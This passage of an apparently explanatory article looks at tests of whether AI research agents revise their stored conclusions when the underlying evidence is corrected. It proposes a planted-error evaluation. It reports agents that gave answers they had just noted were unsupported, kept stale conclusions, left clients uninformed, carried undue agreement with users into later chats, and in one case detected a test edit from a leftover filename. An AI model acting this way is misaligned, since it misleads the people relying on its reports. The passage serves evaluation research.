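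| Model | Right with the data | Right without any data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Right and responsive to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

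On average, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time but met the stricter standard only 41% of the time. After a withdrawal they still received 77% of the credit, and they followed only 61% of the reversals. Harmless changes altered their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

The agents often noticed that evidence was missing. In one run, Opus 5.5 had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels, after the researchers had deleted that gene from the dataset. It reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of withdrawal runs, the Claude agents said that the data weren't enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

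The questions forced the agents to choose, which explains much of the 77%. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the credit fell to 31%, and the agents never chose that option on intact data. Ignoring a reversal can also be reasonable if the data contradict well-established biology, but most runs that kept the old answer didn't mention a conflict. On ten questions, replacing gene names with codes raised the share of reversals followed from 58% to 93%, so the agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge probably interfered.

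None of these agents had a conclusion of its own to give up, because each run started from scratch. The old answer came from training or from ruling out the other options. Testing revision requires an error that the agent has already used in later work.

### Planting errors in the agent's notes

Kwon (2026) describes a simple version of this test in *Reclaim Evaluation*. Kwon leads a model to accept a wrong figure, such as a total of $55 for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and condenses the conversation into a short note. In a new session, Kwon points out the mistake without giving the right answer. Code then checks whether the model reaches $46, which it can do only if the note kept the prices.

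When their notes contained only the wrong conclusion, four of the eight models tested repeated it, but when the note was empty, the same four answered that they did not know. The other four declined to answer, but repeated the wrong conclusion 72–100% of the time when they had to fill in an answer field. A test of revision should therefore always accept "unknown" as an answer.

Kwon's test has no sound conclusions that the model could wrongly drop. A fuller test for a research agent would work like this:

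1. Copy a project into a closed environment, with stand-ins for the client and anyone else who receives reports.
2. Before the agent starts, plant errors in some source records. Prepare harmless changes for others, and use code to work out what each later announcement should do to each conclusion.
3. Let the agent do the research, save its conclusions and send its reports. Record which planted errors it used, and give it separate credit for any that it caught itself.
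4. Let several sessions of other work pass, including at least one in which the agent condenses its notes.
5. Announce the corrections and the harmless changes in the same style, some prominently and some in passing. Name the record, but not the conclusions that depend on it.
6. In a new session, inspect the store, request work that depends on the conclusions, and read the messages the agent sent. Repeat this a few sessions later.

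In the steel study, note A is the planted error, and separate copies of the project could receive these announcements:

| Announcement | C1 (25%) | C2 (coated steel loses less) | C3 (meets the 22% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A has a new file name | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Note A has a typing error: the gauge reads 4 too high, not 5 | Change to 24.4% | Keep | Keep |
| Note A is unreliable | Withdraw | Keep | Withdraw |
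| The gauge reads 5 too low | Change to 20% | Keep | Reverse |

The second row catches an agent that reverses C3 whenever C1 changes. The right answer for C2 is "keep" in every row, and an agent could guess it, so some copies should use readings in which the coated samples lost more metal. The evaluator can find other guessable conclusions by asking the agent the same questions without the records.

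The files also mustn't contain clues that they were edited. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every version, including the originals, through the same program.

### Why the store needs inspecting too

A test that stops at the first corrected answer can miss an error that remains in the agent's notes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repairs on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. Their method, which follows dependency links, produced the right answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a model judged what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired notes again, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time with their method and 12.1% with the alternative.

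Telling an agent about a mistake may also do little to correct its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests personal agents that carry undue agreement with a user from one chat into later ones. For one agent, withdrawing the claim in conversation lowered the later failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while explicitly editing the memory lowered it to 30.3%.

### What to count

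| Measure | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Stale conclusions still used | The old answer is still current in the store, or the agent uses it in later work | Conclusions that needed revision |
| Sound conclusions wrongly dropped | The agent withdraws or changes a conclusion that its remaining support justifies | Conclusions that should have stayed |
| Dependents missed | The agent never reviews an item built on the faulty record | All conclusions, plans and reports built on it |
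| Checks spent | Re-derivations, measurements and model calls | The number needed to recheck everything |
| People not told | Someone who relied on a changed recommendation gets no notice, or one that leaves out the change | Everyone who needed a notice |

A revision counts only if the result is right. An agent that changes C1 from 25% to the uncorrected 22.2% fails, even though it has stopped using the old figure.

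Suppose a test includes 40 conclusions that an agent should revise and 40 that it should keep. If the agent revises 34 of the first group, it makes 85% of the needed revisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93% because there are so few cases. That rate doesn't measure how often the agent drops conclusions it should keep. If it drops 10 of the second group, that error rate is 25%, with an interval of about 14% to 40%.

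Scoring agents on the first figure alone would reward them for withdrawing conclusions indiscriminately. If all 40 revisions were withdrawals, an agent that retracted everything in its store would score 100%. A second agent that made 31 of the revisions and dropped only one sound conclusion would score 78% on revisions, below the first agent's 85%, but would make 10 mistakes instead of 16.

Testing with equal numbers of faulty and sound conclusions also makes wrongful withdrawals look rarer than they would be in many projects. If a correction affects 100 conclusions and only 25 need revision, the first agent would on average fix 21 and wrongly drop 19, so nearly half of its changes would do harm. The two kinds of mistake aren't equally serious, though. The agent can re-derive a dropped conclusion if it still has the source records, whereas a stale one may lead the client to buy the wrong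 coating. An evaluator should report both rates and weigh them according to the intended use.

The count of missed dependents helps explain why the agent failed to revise six conclusions. If it never opened four of them, its links or its search need work. If it opened the other two and left them unchanged, it weighed the evidence badly.

### How many cases are enough

The intervals above assume 40 independent cases. If the 40 conclusions rest on eight planted errors, five to each, one missing link could spoil five results at once. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 40 cases carry as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent cases. The interval around 85% then widens to about 59–96%. Planting many separate errors across several projects is better than counting many conclusions that rest on one error.

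Zhang and Li allowed for this by resampling whole questions instead of single runs. They found that Opus 5.5 followed 59% of reversals, with an interval of 39–80%. Treating its 54 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 46–71%.

Comparing two agents takes more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true revision rates of 85% and 75%, an evaluator needs about 250 independent cases per agent, or fewer if both agents face the same planted errors. Small samples can easily produce the wrong ranking. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports a comparison that reversed, from 0.704 versus 0.614 with a sample of 50 to 0.622 versus 0.646 with a sample of 100.

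### What existing benchmarks leave out

According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), researchers usually judge an agent's memory only by whether the whole task succeeds. Most benchmarks that examine changing beliefs, including STALE and Supersede, use everyday facts about people. *BeliefShift* (2026) has 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, but they are conversations with a user. Other benchmarks use artificial rules, as in Park and colleagues' candidate-choosing task. Wang and colleagues wrote test histories for Tether that include research pipelines, but in simulated chats.

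*The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) comes closer to laboratory work. Pan and Chen generate pairs of research histories that differ in one decisive value, and code checks whether the model's decision changes when it should. For example, a result with *p* = 0.03 can confirm a hypothesis if the researcher fixed the analysis in advance, but not if the researcher picked it from twenty outcomes. Pairs are a stricter test than single cases. Phi-3.5-mini, given the relevant facts already worked out, made 61% of single decisions correctly but got the relation between paired decisions right only 44% of the time. However, each case involves only one decision, and all four models in the main test were small.

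*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests long analyses with 68 tasks built from real data-analysis notebooks. Each task has about 33 requests, some of which change a definition or return to an earlier version of the analysis. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% correctly, and accuracy fell by almost 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. Part of that drop may be due to later requests being harder, rather than to forgetting. Because the user asks for each change, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can discover that an earlier result was wrong. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 problems built from mathematics and physics papers, but these test whether an agent reuses earlier results, not whether it withdraws them.

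*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of 75 tasks taken from researchers' own sessions with agents during real, ongoing research. The agent receives the project's files as they stood at the time, including outdated versions and failed attempts, and has to carry out the next request. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%. Three other models passed about 69% of the time when the checks covered only the requested output and general good practice, but only 28–40% of the time when the checks also covered earlier decisions and the project's own material.

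Agents often do what the latest request asks while breaking something settled earlier. But each task is a single step, and its background summary lists only the earlier requests that still apply. The agent has to recognise outdated files, but it doesn't have to work out which earlier requests have lapsed.

Few tests follow real research for weeks. The open problems that Lee and colleagues set took agents a median of 3 to 20 hours, depending on the model. *Always-On Agents* discusses two discovery systems, including DeepScientist, whose saved findings steer a month-long search for new methods. It notes that neither system measures recovery after a finding is retracted.

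Many of these benchmarks also use a model as judge. In LongDS-Bench, the judge agreed with people on 93% of answers. But a judge with an outdated answer key can penalise the right revision. Zhang and Li gave Opus 5.5 the original key and had it score runs that followed reversed evidence and runs that didn't. The runs that followed it scored higher only 12% of the time. Telling the judge that matching the key wasn't enough raised this to 83%. The planted-error test can mostly avoid the problem, because code can compare C1 with 20% and look up its status. A reader still has to grade the notice to the client, and should have the corrected figures and a list of what the notice must contain.
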